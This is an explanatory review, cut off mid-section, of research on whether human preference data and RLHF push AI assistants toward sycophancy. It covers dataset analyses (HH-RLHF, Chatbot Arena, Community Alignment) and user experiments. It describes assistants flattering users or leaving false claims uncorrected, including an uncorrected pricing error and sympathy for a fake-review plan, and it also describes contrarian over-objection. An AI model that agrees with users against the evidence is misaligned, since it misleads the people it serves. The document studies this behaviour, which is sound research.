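# Do user preferences select against AI systems that disagree with them?

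## What it means for preferences to select against disagreement

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT is a language model, a text-producing program that a company has trained to answer people's requests. Part of that training relies on human approval. People compare answers, press thumbs-up or thumbs-down buttons, or come back the next day, and companies use the records to shape the next version. Many researchers suspect that this process favours assistants that agree with their users. If people mark an answer down for telling them they are wrong, training and product testing will tend to remove such answers, even if nobody intends it.

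Suppose a shop owner asks an assistant to polish a plan to raise prices by 20% in November and cut them by 20% in January. The plan wrongly says the cut will return prices to where they started. A $100 coat would go up to $120 and then down to $96, which is 4% below its starting price. One assistant polishes the wording and leaves the mistake in, while another points out the mistake before polishing. Someone then chooses the better reply, and a company may train on that choice.

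### Agreement is not the same as sycophancy

Disagreement here means any response that does not endorse the user's stated or implied position. A correction is disagreement about a fact, such as the 4%. Pushback is disagreement with a plan, a judgement or an objection. An assistant pushes back if it warns that the November rise will drive away regular customers, or if it stands by its arithmetic after the owner insists that plus 20 and minus 20 make zero.

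Warranted contradiction is disagreement that the evidence available to the assistant supports. The objection to the plan's arithmetic is warranted because the plan contains every number the assistant needs. The warning about regular customers might not be, if the assistant knows nothing about the shop. A warranted objection can still turn out to be wrong, because the standard is the evidence available at the time.

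Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or deferring to a user when the facts or merits do not justify it. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to a Greek term for a person who made false accusations for private gain. In modern English it means servile flattery to win favour. Both senses assume a motive, but the definition used for language models does not require one, because it compares the response with the merits of what the user wrote. Batzner and colleagues would still prefer a plainer term, such as "agreeableness bias", wherever researchers have not tested how people perceive the responses.

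Researchers can measure inappropriate agreement more directly than any other part of sycophancy. It means endorsing, or failing to challenge, a claim that called for correction or qualification. *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a 2026 Meta study by Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, builds its measure around it. An automated grader first labels the user's claim with a category such as valid, refuted, contested, a matter of values, or a private experience that no outsider can check. It then places the response on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. Both labels are needed to tell whether the agreement was inappropriate.

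*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic when the user gives a cue, the reply shifts towards it, and the shift results in a loss of "epistemic integrity", meaning grounding in truth, evidence and due correction. Politeness and warmth alone do not count. The assistant that merely polished the price plan meets this definition, even though it never told the owner "you are right". The plan's false statement is the cue, the reply proceeds as if the statement were true, and the owner goes away with a wrong number. *ELEPHANT* (2025) uses the sociological idea of "face", a person's desired self-image in a social encounter, and similarly classes avoiding a correction as sycophantic when the situation called for one.

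The assistant must also be able to work out the right answer. One that cannot do percentages would leave the mistake in too, but out of ignorance. The experiments in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) therefore cover only questions that the model answers correctly when the user has not suggested an answer.

Three cases show why a count of agreements cannot stand in for a count of sycophantic replies.

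Suppose the owner had planned a 20% rise followed by a cut of one sixth. The claim that prices return to their starting point would then be true, and an assistant that agreed with it would be doing its job. Under the original plan the claim is false, so agreeing with it is sycophantic.

The third case has no prices in it. A woman writes that she did something wrong by refusing to lend her brother money she needed for rent, and the assistant tells her that she did nothing wrong. This is disagreement, and on those facts it is warranted, yet she will probably be glad to read it. Conversation analysts have described the pattern among humans. Speer (2019), in *Reconsidering self‐deprecation as a communication practice*, summarises work by Anita Pomerantz, who found that the expected reply to an assessment is usually agreement, but that after self-criticism it flips: "I'm so dumb" calls for "No,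 you're not dumb". (Speer also notes exceptions. Therapists tend to explore a self-criticism and leave it uncontradicted.)

If the woman had secretly spent her brother's savings, the same comforting words would be sycophantic. Telling her that she did nothing wrong would contradict her statement and also flatter her. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give "You did what's right for you" as an example of a reply that rejects the user's literal statement but still validates the user. They call the wider phenomenon social sycophancy, which means affirming the person, including their actions and self-image, more than the situation merits. A grader that checked only whether the reply matched the user's statement would count both versions of the case as plain disagreement and miss the flattery in the version where she spent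 the savings.

A contrarian model has the opposite failing. It objects to sound claims too often because its training rewarded objection itself. It would find something to dispute even in the correct plan, the one with the one-sixth cut. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes a simple test for this, using questions the model has answered incorrectly. A simulated user suggests the right answer while admitting to being unsure, and the test counts how often the model accepts it.

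### How a preference reaches a model

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, withdrew an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model that had flattered users, then described its own training process in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). That post and the standard account of preference training in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) together give a fair outline of how user preferences shape a model's behavior.

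A company starts with a model that has learned from a large body of text, and trains it further on examples of good answers. A person then sees two replies to the same request, such as the two versions of the price plan, and picks one. Records of such choices are called preference data. A single record carries very little information because it shows that the person picked the polished plan, but not whether they picked it for its headline, its brevity or its omission of the 4%.

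Developers next train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It gives each reply a score, and the difference between two scores determines the predicted probability that people would prefer one reply to the other. The reward model learns regularities in the choices, not the reasons behind them. If people choose replies that agree with the user more often than replies that correct the user, the model can learn that pattern as readily as it learns a preference for clear headlines.

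The assistant then writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant to make high-scoring replies more likely. This training method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers usually penalise the assistant for drifting from the starting model, which keeps it from producing strange text that happens to score highly. The optimisation strength, written β, is how far they let training move the model from its starting behaviour towards higher reward.

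Approval is rarely the only thing a model is rewarded for. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, whether users like the answers, and conformity with its Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, which covers the October 2026 revision, names five values that now organise the guidance, beginning with faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Whether approval outweighs the other signals in practice depends on how much each one counts in training, and companies seldom publish those weightings.

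After training a candidate model, a company still has to decide whether to release it. At OpenAI, as of the 2025 post, staff ran the candidate through test questions and safety checks, and experts talked to it. The company then ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version while others kept the old one, and compared thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Staff weighed all this and decided whether to launch. After launch, users stayed or left, and their feedback could enter the next round of training.

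User preferences can therefore affect an assistant at several points. An assistant never trained on user ratings could still lose an A/B test because it corrected people, or pass the test and lose customers afterwards. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in the preprint of their article, describe how the effects could compound if people do prefer agreement. Users would come to rely more on the agreeable assistant, developers would have little reason to change it, and positive feedback would train the next model toward agreement.

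### Whose approval, and when

"User preference" covers several quite different measurements, and the price plan would come out differently in each.

Paid raters often compare replies to requests that are not their own. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. A rater who doesn't own the shop and takes no pride in the plan might accept the correction more readily. But the rater also has no money at stake, and perhaps no reason to check the sum. Ratings also depend on the instructions annotators receive and on who is recruited. Bhattacharjee and colleagues contrast HH-RLHF with Community Alignment, whose annotators come from five countries and whose designers wanted to capture differences in values.

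Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons record the judgment of the person who wrote the prompt. Votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare replies that usually come from two different models, are similar. Here the owner judges a reply about their own plan seconds after reading it, two months before the January cut.

Return visits come later and take some effort, so they seem like stronger evidence of what users prefer than a click. But they depend on more than the reply, including the product's price, its speed and the user's habits. They also don't reflect mistakes that the user never discovers. Suppose the owner sells 500 coats in January at $96, believing the price is back at $100. The shop takes in $2,000 less than planned, but if the owner blames a slow month, they remain satisfied with the assistant that didn't correct the error.

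Stated preferences are what people say they want in a survey or in an assistant's settings. A user may sincerely ask for an assistant that points out mistakes, then press thumbs-down when it does.

None of these is quite the same as a considered preference, which is what a person would choose after learning the facts and seeing the consequences. For the owner, that means choosing between the two replies after seeing the January accounts. Researchers can approximate it by telling people the truth and asking again, or by waiting until the consequences are clear before asking.

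The agreeability gap summarizes comparison data as the share of comparisons in which the preferred reply is the more agreeable one, minus the share in which it is the less agreeable one. If the preferred reply were more agreeable in 40 comparisons out of 100, less agreeable in 30 and equally agreeable in the rest, the gap would be 10 percentage points. A positive gap does not by itself show that raters prefer sycophancy, because raters who cared only about truth would also produce one if most users in the data made correct claims.

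### The claim in four premises

The claim that user preferences select against disagreement is a chain:

1. People rate disagreement lower than agreement.
2. They do so even when the disagreement is warranted, and they would still do so on reflection.
3. Training on such ratings makes models disagree less.
4. Companies and users keep the models that result.

The argument requires all of its premises. If only the second were false, raters would mostly be penalising bad objections, and training on their preferences would usefully discourage them.

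The first premise would be refuted if users chose each of two replies equally often when the replies matched in length, tone and quality and differed only in whether they endorsed the user's position. In the price-plan example, the correcting reply is longer and keeps the owner waiting for the polished text, so it could lose because of the delay rather than the disagreement. Praise and comfort also need to be separated from agreement, because people who are blaming themselves welcome being contradicted.

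The second premise can fail in two ways. The agreeability gap might vanish or reverse among users who are wrong. Or it might persist among them but disappear once they learn the facts, as when the owner sees the accounts and then prefers the reply that caught the mistake. In that case, the thumbs-down reflected momentary annoyance, and a company could fix much of the problem by asking users later. But the owner might know about the $2,000 and still prefer to have had the plan back without comment. A company that trains on approval would then be giving the owner what they want, and a critic would have to object on other grounds, such as the interests of the owner or the shop's staff.

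Testing the third premise requires an experiment on models. Researchers could train two copies of one model, the first on ratings as they came in and the second on ratings rebalanced so that agreement wins no more often than disagreement. It would count against the premise if both copies then endorsed false claims equally often, or if endorsement of false claims stayed flat as β rose. If a model already went along with false claims before any preference training, the premise could still hold, but the text the model first learned from would be part of the cause.

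The fourth premise is about institutions and markets, where clean tests are scarce. Evidence against it would be companies repeatedly deciding that versions that had won their A/B tests were too agreeable to release, or users moving to an assistant that corrects them more than an equally capable rival at the same price. Assistants differ in many ways at once, so a single withdrawn release or popular product is weak evidence. A pattern across many releases and several companies would be stronger.

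## Whether preference datasets reward agreement

Several research groups and companies have published large preference datasets, so researchers can check the first premise against choices people have already made. They identify which reply in each pair agreed more with the user, then count how often that reply won. In most such counts since 2023, it won somewhat more often than it lost. How worrying this is depends on whether the user was right, which the early analyses did not record.

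### Anthropic's helpfulness ratings

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, took 15,000 pairs of replies from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of crowdworker preferences. GPT-4 compared the replies in each pair on 23 features, including truthfulness, politeness, concision, assertiveness and agreement with the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Each comparison scored +1 if reply A had more of the feature, −1 if reply B did, and 0 if they were equal.

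The researchers then fitted a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + … + α₂₃φ₂₃)

Here each φ is a feature comparison, each α is its estimated weight, and σ converts the sum into a probability between 0 and 1. If the replies are equal on every feature, the sum is zero and the probability is 50%. The regression was Bayesian. It started from the assumption that each weight was probably near zero and equally likely to be positive or negative, then adjusted the weights only as far as the choices supported.

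The regression used 23 features and correctly predicted the crowdworkers' choice in 71.3% of the pairs held back from the fitting. A reward model with 52 billion parameters, trained on the same data, was about as accurate, at about 72%.

Agreement with the user was among the strongest predictors of which reply people preferred. It stayed near the top when Sharma and colleagues left out a sixth of the data or one of the other features, although assertiveness sometimes overtook it. But even the largest effects were only around 6 percentage points, so a reply that agreed more with the user but was otherwise equal would be preferred at most about 56 times in 100. Truthfulness also raised a reply's chances.

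Because the regression also includes truthfulness, the weight on agreement is not simply a by-product of users often being right, at least to the extent that GPT-4 could tell which reply was truer. However, the agreement feature is too broad, because it covers preferences as well as beliefs. If a user mentions being vegetarian and gets a recipe without meat, the reply matches their preferences but isn't sycophantic. The regression also applies a single weight to agreement across all prompts, so it cannot show whether raters treat agreement differently when the user is wrong and agreeing would be less truthful.

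### Convincing falsehoods against corrections

To study mistaken users directly, Sharma and colleagues assembled 266 misconceptions, ranging from "climate change is a hoax" to the belief that the sun is yellow when viewed from space. They sorted these into eight levels of difficulty, using the probability Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned to each being true. They paired each misconception with three replies. One corrected the user without elaborating, another corrected the user and explained why, and the third, sycophantic reply agreed with the user. To make the sycophantic reply as persuasive as possible, they had a model write 4,096 versions and used a reward model to select the best.

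The reward model behind Claude 2 scored the sycophantic reply above a correction with no explanation for 95% of the misconceptions. The sycophantic reply was a highly polished argument and the correction a flat statement, so this comparison measures polish as much as agreement. When the correction included an explanation, it usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but it still lost 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions.

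Five crowdworkers judged each pair, seeing only the explained correction and the sycophantic reply. They tended to choose the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They had no internet access to check anything, and they were not the people who held the misconception. The experiment therefore measured how often people fail to spot a well-argued falsehood, not whether they dislike being corrected. Either tendency would put inappropriate agreement into preference data, but fact-checking tools would help raters who cannot tell which reply is right and do little for users who are annoyed at being corrected.

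### Requests for personal advice

Much of what people ask an assistant has no answer that anyone can look up. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, an early version of the ELEPHANT paper, picked out 1,404 requests for personal advice from three datasets: 946 from PRISM, 359 from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 99 from UltraFeedback, a collection built on AI feedback. GPT-4o labelled the preferred and rejected replies for four behaviours:

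- emotional validation, meaning reassurance and empathy without criticism;
- indirect language, meaning hedges and suggestions in place of firm guidance;
- indirect action, meaning advice that stops at coping or talking and leaves the person's situation as it was;
- accepting framing, meaning that the reply takes the user's premise as given.

In one of the paper's examples of framing, a longboarder who has had some bad falls and was nearly hit by a car asks how to become more fearless. A reply could accept the framing and offer tips, or challenge it by suggesting that some fear is protecting the longboarder.

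Cheng and colleagues found that preferred replies showed significantly more emotional validation and more indirect language than rejected ones, but they found no difference in indirect action or in accepting framing. Accepting framing, which means leaving a bad premise unchallenged, is the closest of the four to inappropriate agreement, so this is some evidence against a strong version of the first premise.

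This evidence is fairly weak, though. On a separate set of advice questions in the same paper, eight assistants accepted the user's framing in 90% of their replies. If the replies in the preference datasets were similar, most pairs contained no reply that challenged the user, so raters had little chance to show whether they preferred one. The version published in 2026 covers four datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues summarise it as finding significantly more social sycophancy in preferred replies, by small margins.

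### Three datasets on one scale

Bhattacharjee and colleagues' own analysis is the largest of the three, and the only one that labels whether each user's claim deserved agreement. They sampled up to 50,000 examples each from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment and kept those in which the user made at least one claim, which left 41,783 graded instances. Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview graded the replies on the seven-step scale from challenge to validation. Community Alignment's annotators had picked one reply out of four, so the researchers compared the chosen reply with each of the other three, which gave 32,891 pairs.

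The agreeability gap in the table is the "more agreeable" share minus the "less agreeable" share, and the last column leaves out the ties.

| Dataset | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Agreeability gap | Wins for the more agreeable reply, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6% | 59% |
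| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5% | 52% |

The column without ties is easier to interpret because it covers only pairs in which one reply was more agreeable than the other. In HH-RLHF, 60.4% of pairs had no tie. The more agreeable reply won in 35.5% of all pairs, which is about 59% of the pairs without ties (35.5/60.4). The share in Chatbot Arena is also about 59% (28.4/48.2). Raters in the two datasets therefore chose the more agreeable reply about equally often when the replies differed in agreeableness, and Chatbot Arena's gap is smaller only because it has more ties. In Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply won 52% of the pairs without ties, where indifference would give 50%.

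A 59–41 split is a modest lean, since people picked the reply that agreed with the user less in about two out of five untied pairs. In Community Alignment's original four-way choices, the winner was the single most agreeable reply only 5.3% of the time, although ties often meant that no single reply was the most agreeable. Language does not explain why Community Alignment looks different. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the count on only its English-language part, the gap was +0.7%.

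### When the user is wrong

Raters who cared only about accuracy would also tend to prefer agreement if most users were right, so the breakdown by type of claim is more informative than the totals. Each figure below is an agreeability gap, and "n/a" marks groups of 100 pairs or fewer.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5% | +14.2% | +4.1% |
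| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1% | +11.5% | +3.1% |
| Contested, factual | +9.8% | +7.8% | +1.1% |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7% | +19.6% | +3.3% |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4% | +23.4% | −2.3% |
| Contested, about the nature of AI | +11.1% | +12.1% | −3.2% |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6% | +7.9% | −1.5% |
| Unsupported, about the user's own character or self-image | n/a | n/a | −7.7% |

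All three datasets favour agreement with valid claims, which is reasonable. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model to associate agreement in general with reward, even if every individual choice was sensible.

The worst figure is for invalid moral claims in Chatbot Arena, where the gap is +23.4%. If ties were as common there as in the rest of the dataset, the more agreeable reply won about 74% of the untied pairs. The category covers users' judgements of other people and their framing of social situations. In one example, which the researchers used to check their grader, a landlord ignored black mould, and his tenant plans to wreck his ratings from several fake accounts and writes that he deserves it. A sycophantic reply sympathises and doesn't object to the fake accounts.

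The same row shows −2.3% for Community Alignment and +3.4% for HH-RLHF, but both are compatible with raters having no preference either way. Groups needed only a little over 100 pairs to appear in the table, and at that size the standard error of a gap is between 5 and 8 percentage points. The Community Alignment gap is therefore too small to show that its annotators penalised false agreement on moral questions. The Chatbot Arena result is far too large to be noise of that kind.

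Among the Americans in Community Alignment, the more agreeable reply won about 59% of untied pairs when the user's factual claim was valid and about 60% when it was invalid, so annotators apparently leaned towards agreement to the same degree whether or not the user was right. When users made contested claims about themselves, the more agreeable reply won only 37% of the time. These groups are small (the figure for invalid factual claims comes from about 125 four-way choices), but they suggest that a dataset's overall gap can be close to zero because opposite tendencies cancel out.

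A second, stricter measure classifies each reply as inappropriately agreeable or not, rather than comparing which reply was more agreeable. In 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the dataset, both replies got the same classification. When only one was inappropriately agreeable, it was preferred about 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 58% in HH-RLHF and 50% in Community Alignment.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also counted the opposite failing, inappropriate pushback, in which a reply strongly challenges a valid claim. When only one of two competing replies did this, that reply won 26% of the time in Chatbot Arena, 41% in HH-RLHF and 39% in Community Alignment. Chatbot Arena voters penalized bad objections much more heavily than they rewarded bad agreement. Part of the apparent penalty for disagreement is therefore a penalty for challenging valid claims.

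### Openness and stakes

The grader also labelled how receptive each user seemed to criticism. The shop owner from the price-plan example would be labelled high in openness for writing "tell me if my sums are off", and low for writing that the plan is final and only needs polishing.

Raters leaned further towards agreement when the user seemed closed to criticism. For valid claims, the gap was +21.8% at low openness and +13.4% at high openness in Chatbot Arena, +19.3% and +13.9% in HH-RLHF, and +8.6% and +3.2% in Community Alignment. When users were wrong but open to hearing it, the gap in Chatbot Arena was −3.5%, so the less agreeable reply won slightly more often. Voters on that site judge replies to their own prompts, so this is weak evidence that people who ask for criticism do not mark an assistant down for providing it. The corresponding gaps in the other two datasets still favoured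 agreement, at +6.7% in HH-RLHF and +4.1% in Community Alignment.

Stakes, meaning how much harm a wrong reply could do, had no consistent effect. From low to high stakes, the gap roughly doubled in Chatbot Arena (+7.8% to +16.3%), fell in HH-RLHF (+12.5% to +2.9%), and barely changed in Community Alignment (+1.0% to +1.8%). This may be because high stakes make people more attached to their own positions but make paid raters more careful about someone else's. The data don't test this explanation, and the datasets differ in many other ways.

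### Why the analyses seem to conflict

Sharma and colleagues concluded that preference data encourage sycophancy, while Bhattacharjee and colleagues concluded that the simple version of that claim is weak. Their results for HH-RLHF, which both groups analysed, differ less than their conclusions do. Sharma and colleagues' regression implies that agreement wins at most about 56% of the time when other features are held equal, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues' count gives 59% without controlling for them. Sharma and colleagues emphasised that agreement ranked high among 23 features, all of which had small effects. Bhattacharjee and colleagues emphasised that the preference for agreement was often largest where agreement was appropriate.

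The analyses also define agreement differently. Sharma and colleagues counted a reply as agreement if it suited the user's tastes, Cheng and colleagues counted warmth and hedging, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues graded the position a reply took on a specific claim. The ELEPHANT measures would record a warm reply that tells the shop owner about the missing 4% as emotional validation, but the Meta grader would record it as a challenge.

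Tone can also affect more technical measures. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three model families with public training data. They compared each model's internal activity on answers that agreed with a user's opinion and answers that did not, and treated the average difference as a "sycophancy direction". They then scored each text in the training data by how far it pointed in that direction. Chosen replies scored slightly higher than rejected ones in all three families' preference data. However, the sources that scored highest across all the training data tended to contain words such as "pleased", "glad" and "fun", so the direction may partly reflect cheerfulness. Preference data also did not consistently score higher than the example conversations used earlier in training.

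The raters and their instructions also differ. HH-RLHF used role-playing crowdworkers, Chatbot Arena used real users, and Community Alignment used annotators from several countries. The prompts differ too. HH-RLHF has a larger share of valid claims than Chatbot Arena, which has more invalid claims and many more users who seem closed to criticism. Claims about the users themselves appear in 37% of Community Alignment's examples, compared with 13% in HH-RLHF and 10% in Chatbot Arena. The mix of prompts cannot fully explain the differences in results, because the datasets still differ when only one type of claim is compared.

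Preference data do not have to favour agreement at all. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) examines pairs in which models wrote both replies and the chosen one was simply of higher quality. Agreement was rare on both sides, at 5.9% of chosen replies and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one reply endorsed a user's false premise, that reply was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. (Models trained on these pairs could still pick up sycophantic agreement, evidently by some other route.)

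### How far these counts can be trusted

Language models graded the replies in all of these analyses, and they often disagree with one another. Bhattacharjee and colleagues regraded many of the HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena pairs with two more models, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Any two graders gave the same answer about which reply in a pair was more agreeable, or whether they tied, for only 54% to 61% of pairs. But the gap was positive with every grader in every dataset, between +7% and +11% for HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena and between +1.5% and +3.4% for Community Alignment.

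Random grading errors would tend to shrink a real gap, so the true lean could be stronger than 59–41. Systematic errors are harder to allow for. The default grader flagged 42% of replies as inappropriate agreement, while Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 31% of the same replies. When three of the paper's authors labelled 299 replies by hand, the default grader matched their majority verdict on 92%. In all 24 disagreements, the grader flagged a reply that the majority did not. The measured rates of inappropriate agreement are therefore probably too high, though comparisons between preferred and rejected replies should be less affected.

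Bhattacharjee and colleagues did not train a model on the preference labels they audited, so their figures measure what raters chose but not how much a model would learn from those choices.

The most serious limit is that nobody randomly assigned which replies agreed with the user. In Chatbot Arena the two replies usually come from different models, and the more agreeable model may also write better, refuse less often or get to the point sooner. Sharma and colleagues' regression adjusts for these differences only if they are among its listed features and GPT-4 judged them correctly. Corrections also tend to be longer and, as with the price plan, a rater may just be impatient for the rest of the reply. Separating impatience from a dislike of being corrected requires an experiment with matched replies.

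## How people rate assistants that disagree with them in experiments

In an experiment, the researcher decides who gets the assistant that disagrees, which removes the main weakness of the preference datasets. At least six groups ran such experiments between 2024 and 2026, and most found that people give lower ratings to an assistant that criticises or challenges them. However, most of the experiments dealt with personal conflicts or political opinions, where nobody can be certain that the disagreement was warranted. They are therefore good tests of the first premise, that people rate disagreement lower, but weaker tests of the second, that people do so even when the assistant is right to disagree.

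### Affirmed or blamed over a personal conflict

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants read one of four dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people ask strangers to judge their behaviour, and imagined having written it. In one dilemma, a man tells his family at Christmas that his wife is six weeks pregnant, and the news reaches his sister-in-law, who had a miscarriage three weeks earlier. In all four dilemmas, the forum had judged the writer to be in the wrong, while GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants then read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or agreed with the forum.

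In the third experiment, each participant described a real dispute of their own to a chatbot and discussed it over eight turns. The chatbot was GPT-4o with hidden instructions to treat the person's actions either as reasonable and justified or as unreasonable and unjustified. Both versions had instructions to be polite and empathic.

Participants in all three experiments rated the affirming replies higher and said they would be more likely to come back with similar questions. The table gives the affirming replies' estimated advantage in points on a seven-point scale, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

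| Experiment | Participants | Response quality | Intention to return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict | 804 | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

The first row comes from a regression that also accounts for the reply's tone, which the researchers varied. The raw difference between the groups' averages was smaller, at 0.42 points for quality and 0.54 for return. In the live chats, people also trusted the affirming chatbot more, by 0.43 points for competence and 0.45 for integrity.

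These differences are moderate. The 0.46-point gap in the live chats is a 9% increase, so the critical chatbot must have averaged about 5 out of 7, which is still a favorable rating. The width of the confidence interval implies that individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the gap is roughly a third of a standard deviation. If the ratings were normally distributed, a random person from the affirming group would give a higher score than a random person from the critical group about 59 times in 100. The more agreeable reply won about the same share of untied pairs in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, but the match is probably a coincidence because the measures are so different.

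In the second experiment, half the participants believed that a person had written the reply, although AI had written every reply. That belief raised the quality rating by 0.64 points, less than the 0.90 points that affirmation added.

There is some reason to think the criticism was warranted in the imagined conflicts, because the forum's users had sided against the writer. But that verdict reflects the users' own norms, and participants did not know what the verdict was. Participants were also judging somebody else's behaviour while pretending it was their own, which may have made criticism easier to take.

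The live chats provide very little evidence about the second premise. In their preprint, Cheng and colleagues instructed the critical chatbot to maintain that the user was in the wrong, whatever the user had done. They also deliberately chose disputes in which a reasonable person could side with either party. Some participants may have rated the chatbot lower because it had misjudged them.

The live experiment also compared something close to a normal assistant with an unusually harsh one. When the researchers gave the same conversations to the ordinary versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5, those models endorsed the users' actions about as often as the affirming chatbot did, and far more often than the critical one.

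The same article is the source of a widely quoted figure. According to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*, a chatbot is "49 percent more likely than a human" to affirm the user's point of view. The figure is a difference in percentage points, not a relative increase. On general requests for advice, human advisers affirmed the person's actions in 39% of the replies that took a clear side, while the 11 models averaged about 87%. That is a gap of 48 points, but the models affirmed people more than twice as often. On the Reddit conflicts, the human verdict never affirmed the user and the models did in 51% of cases, so a relative increase can't be calculated. On the third set of prompts, about potentially harmful actions, the models' rate was 47%. The average of 48, 51 and 47 rounds to 49, which is probably where the headline figure came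 from.

Those percentages leave out replies that took no explicit side, which made up between 57% and 86% of the replies to the advice questions, depending on the model. An assistant that usually avoids judging the user can therefore still have a very high score.

### Adding a neutral assistant

A critical assistant could get lower ratings because people enjoy affirmation or because they resent criticism. Telling these apart requires an assistant that neither affirms nor criticizes. Cheng and colleagues did not include one, and they noted that people often took "neutral" replies as implicit approval.

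Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying*, produced the non-sycophantic replies in two steps. GPT-4o first wrote a reply with no instructions about which side to take, and a second pass then removed any validating language. The sycophantic version was instructed to support the user's views. Both versions had the same instructions on tone and formatting.

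In one experiment, 391 people described a personal situation on which they wanted advice, discussed it with one of the two versions, and rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations), on recognizing the person's strengths (0.73), and on making them certain about what to do (0.39). The score for recognizing strengths is close to a check that the assistant followed its instructions, which were to validate people. For practical advice and new perspectives, the difference was only 0.07 standard deviations and could easily be chance.

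This may help to interpret the quality ratings in Cheng and colleagues' experiments. Someone who gives one overall score to a conversation about a quarrel may be partly rating how it felt. If the ratings by Ibrahim and colleagues' participants are typical, a good part of the advantage of affirmation comes from that feeling.

In a separate experiment, 500 people chose between assistants directly. Each described a personal situation and then had a three-turn conversation with each of three unlabelled assistants, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging. The challenging assistant's conversation began with a hidden exchange in which it was asked to point out flaws and contradictions in the user's reasoning. Participants then chose the assistant they would most like to continue talking to, and 54.6% picked the sycophantic one, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Neither the order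 of the assistants nor the subject discussed made a detectable difference.

The reported test statistic (a chi-square of 103.35) implies that the other two assistants received 125 and 102 votes, each between a fifth and a quarter of the total. That gap is small enough to be chance, whereas the neutral assistant should have been far ahead of the challenging one if people mainly wanted to avoid being challenged. People therefore seem to have chosen the sycophantic assistant more because they liked affirmation than because they disliked challenge. This evidence is only suggestive because the votes record only first choices, and many people who picked the sycophantic assistant may have strongly preferred the neutral one to the challenging one.

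When participants explained their choice, those who picked the sycophantic assistant were more likely to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who picked the challenging one to say it was easiest to talk to. Those who preferred the challenging assistant were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they said their favourite gave the most useful advice. Both groups therefore thought they were getting useful advice, but they seem to have differed in what else they wanted from the conversation.

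Nobody knows how many of these users needed to be challenged. The challenging assistant looked for flaws in everyone's reasoning, even when they had thought their problem through, so some of the 54.6% may have been right to prefer an assistant that agreed with them.

### Political opinions

People also seem to prefer chatbots that agree with them when they discuss politics. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people, covering four political topics and four language models. Some chatbots validated participants' beliefs and others challenged them. Participants consistently preferred the validating chatbots and chose to interact with them. They also saw those chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased.

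Given that last result, a company could ask its users to reward only fairness and still collect ratings that favour agreement, because users who mark down a disagreeing chatbot for being biased will sincerely believe they are reporting a fault.

It is harder to say whether the chatbots' disagreement was warranted. Political questions combine facts with values, and a chatbot that challenges whatever the user believes will sometimes argue against the better-supported side. Participants who called such a chatbot biased may have had reason to, since its position depended on theirs. The validating chatbot's position also depended on theirs, but they did not criticize it for that.

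### How much agreement people want

Two experiments from late 2026 suggest that making an ordinary assistant more agreeable does not keep raising its ratings, which would mean that people like agreement only up to a point.

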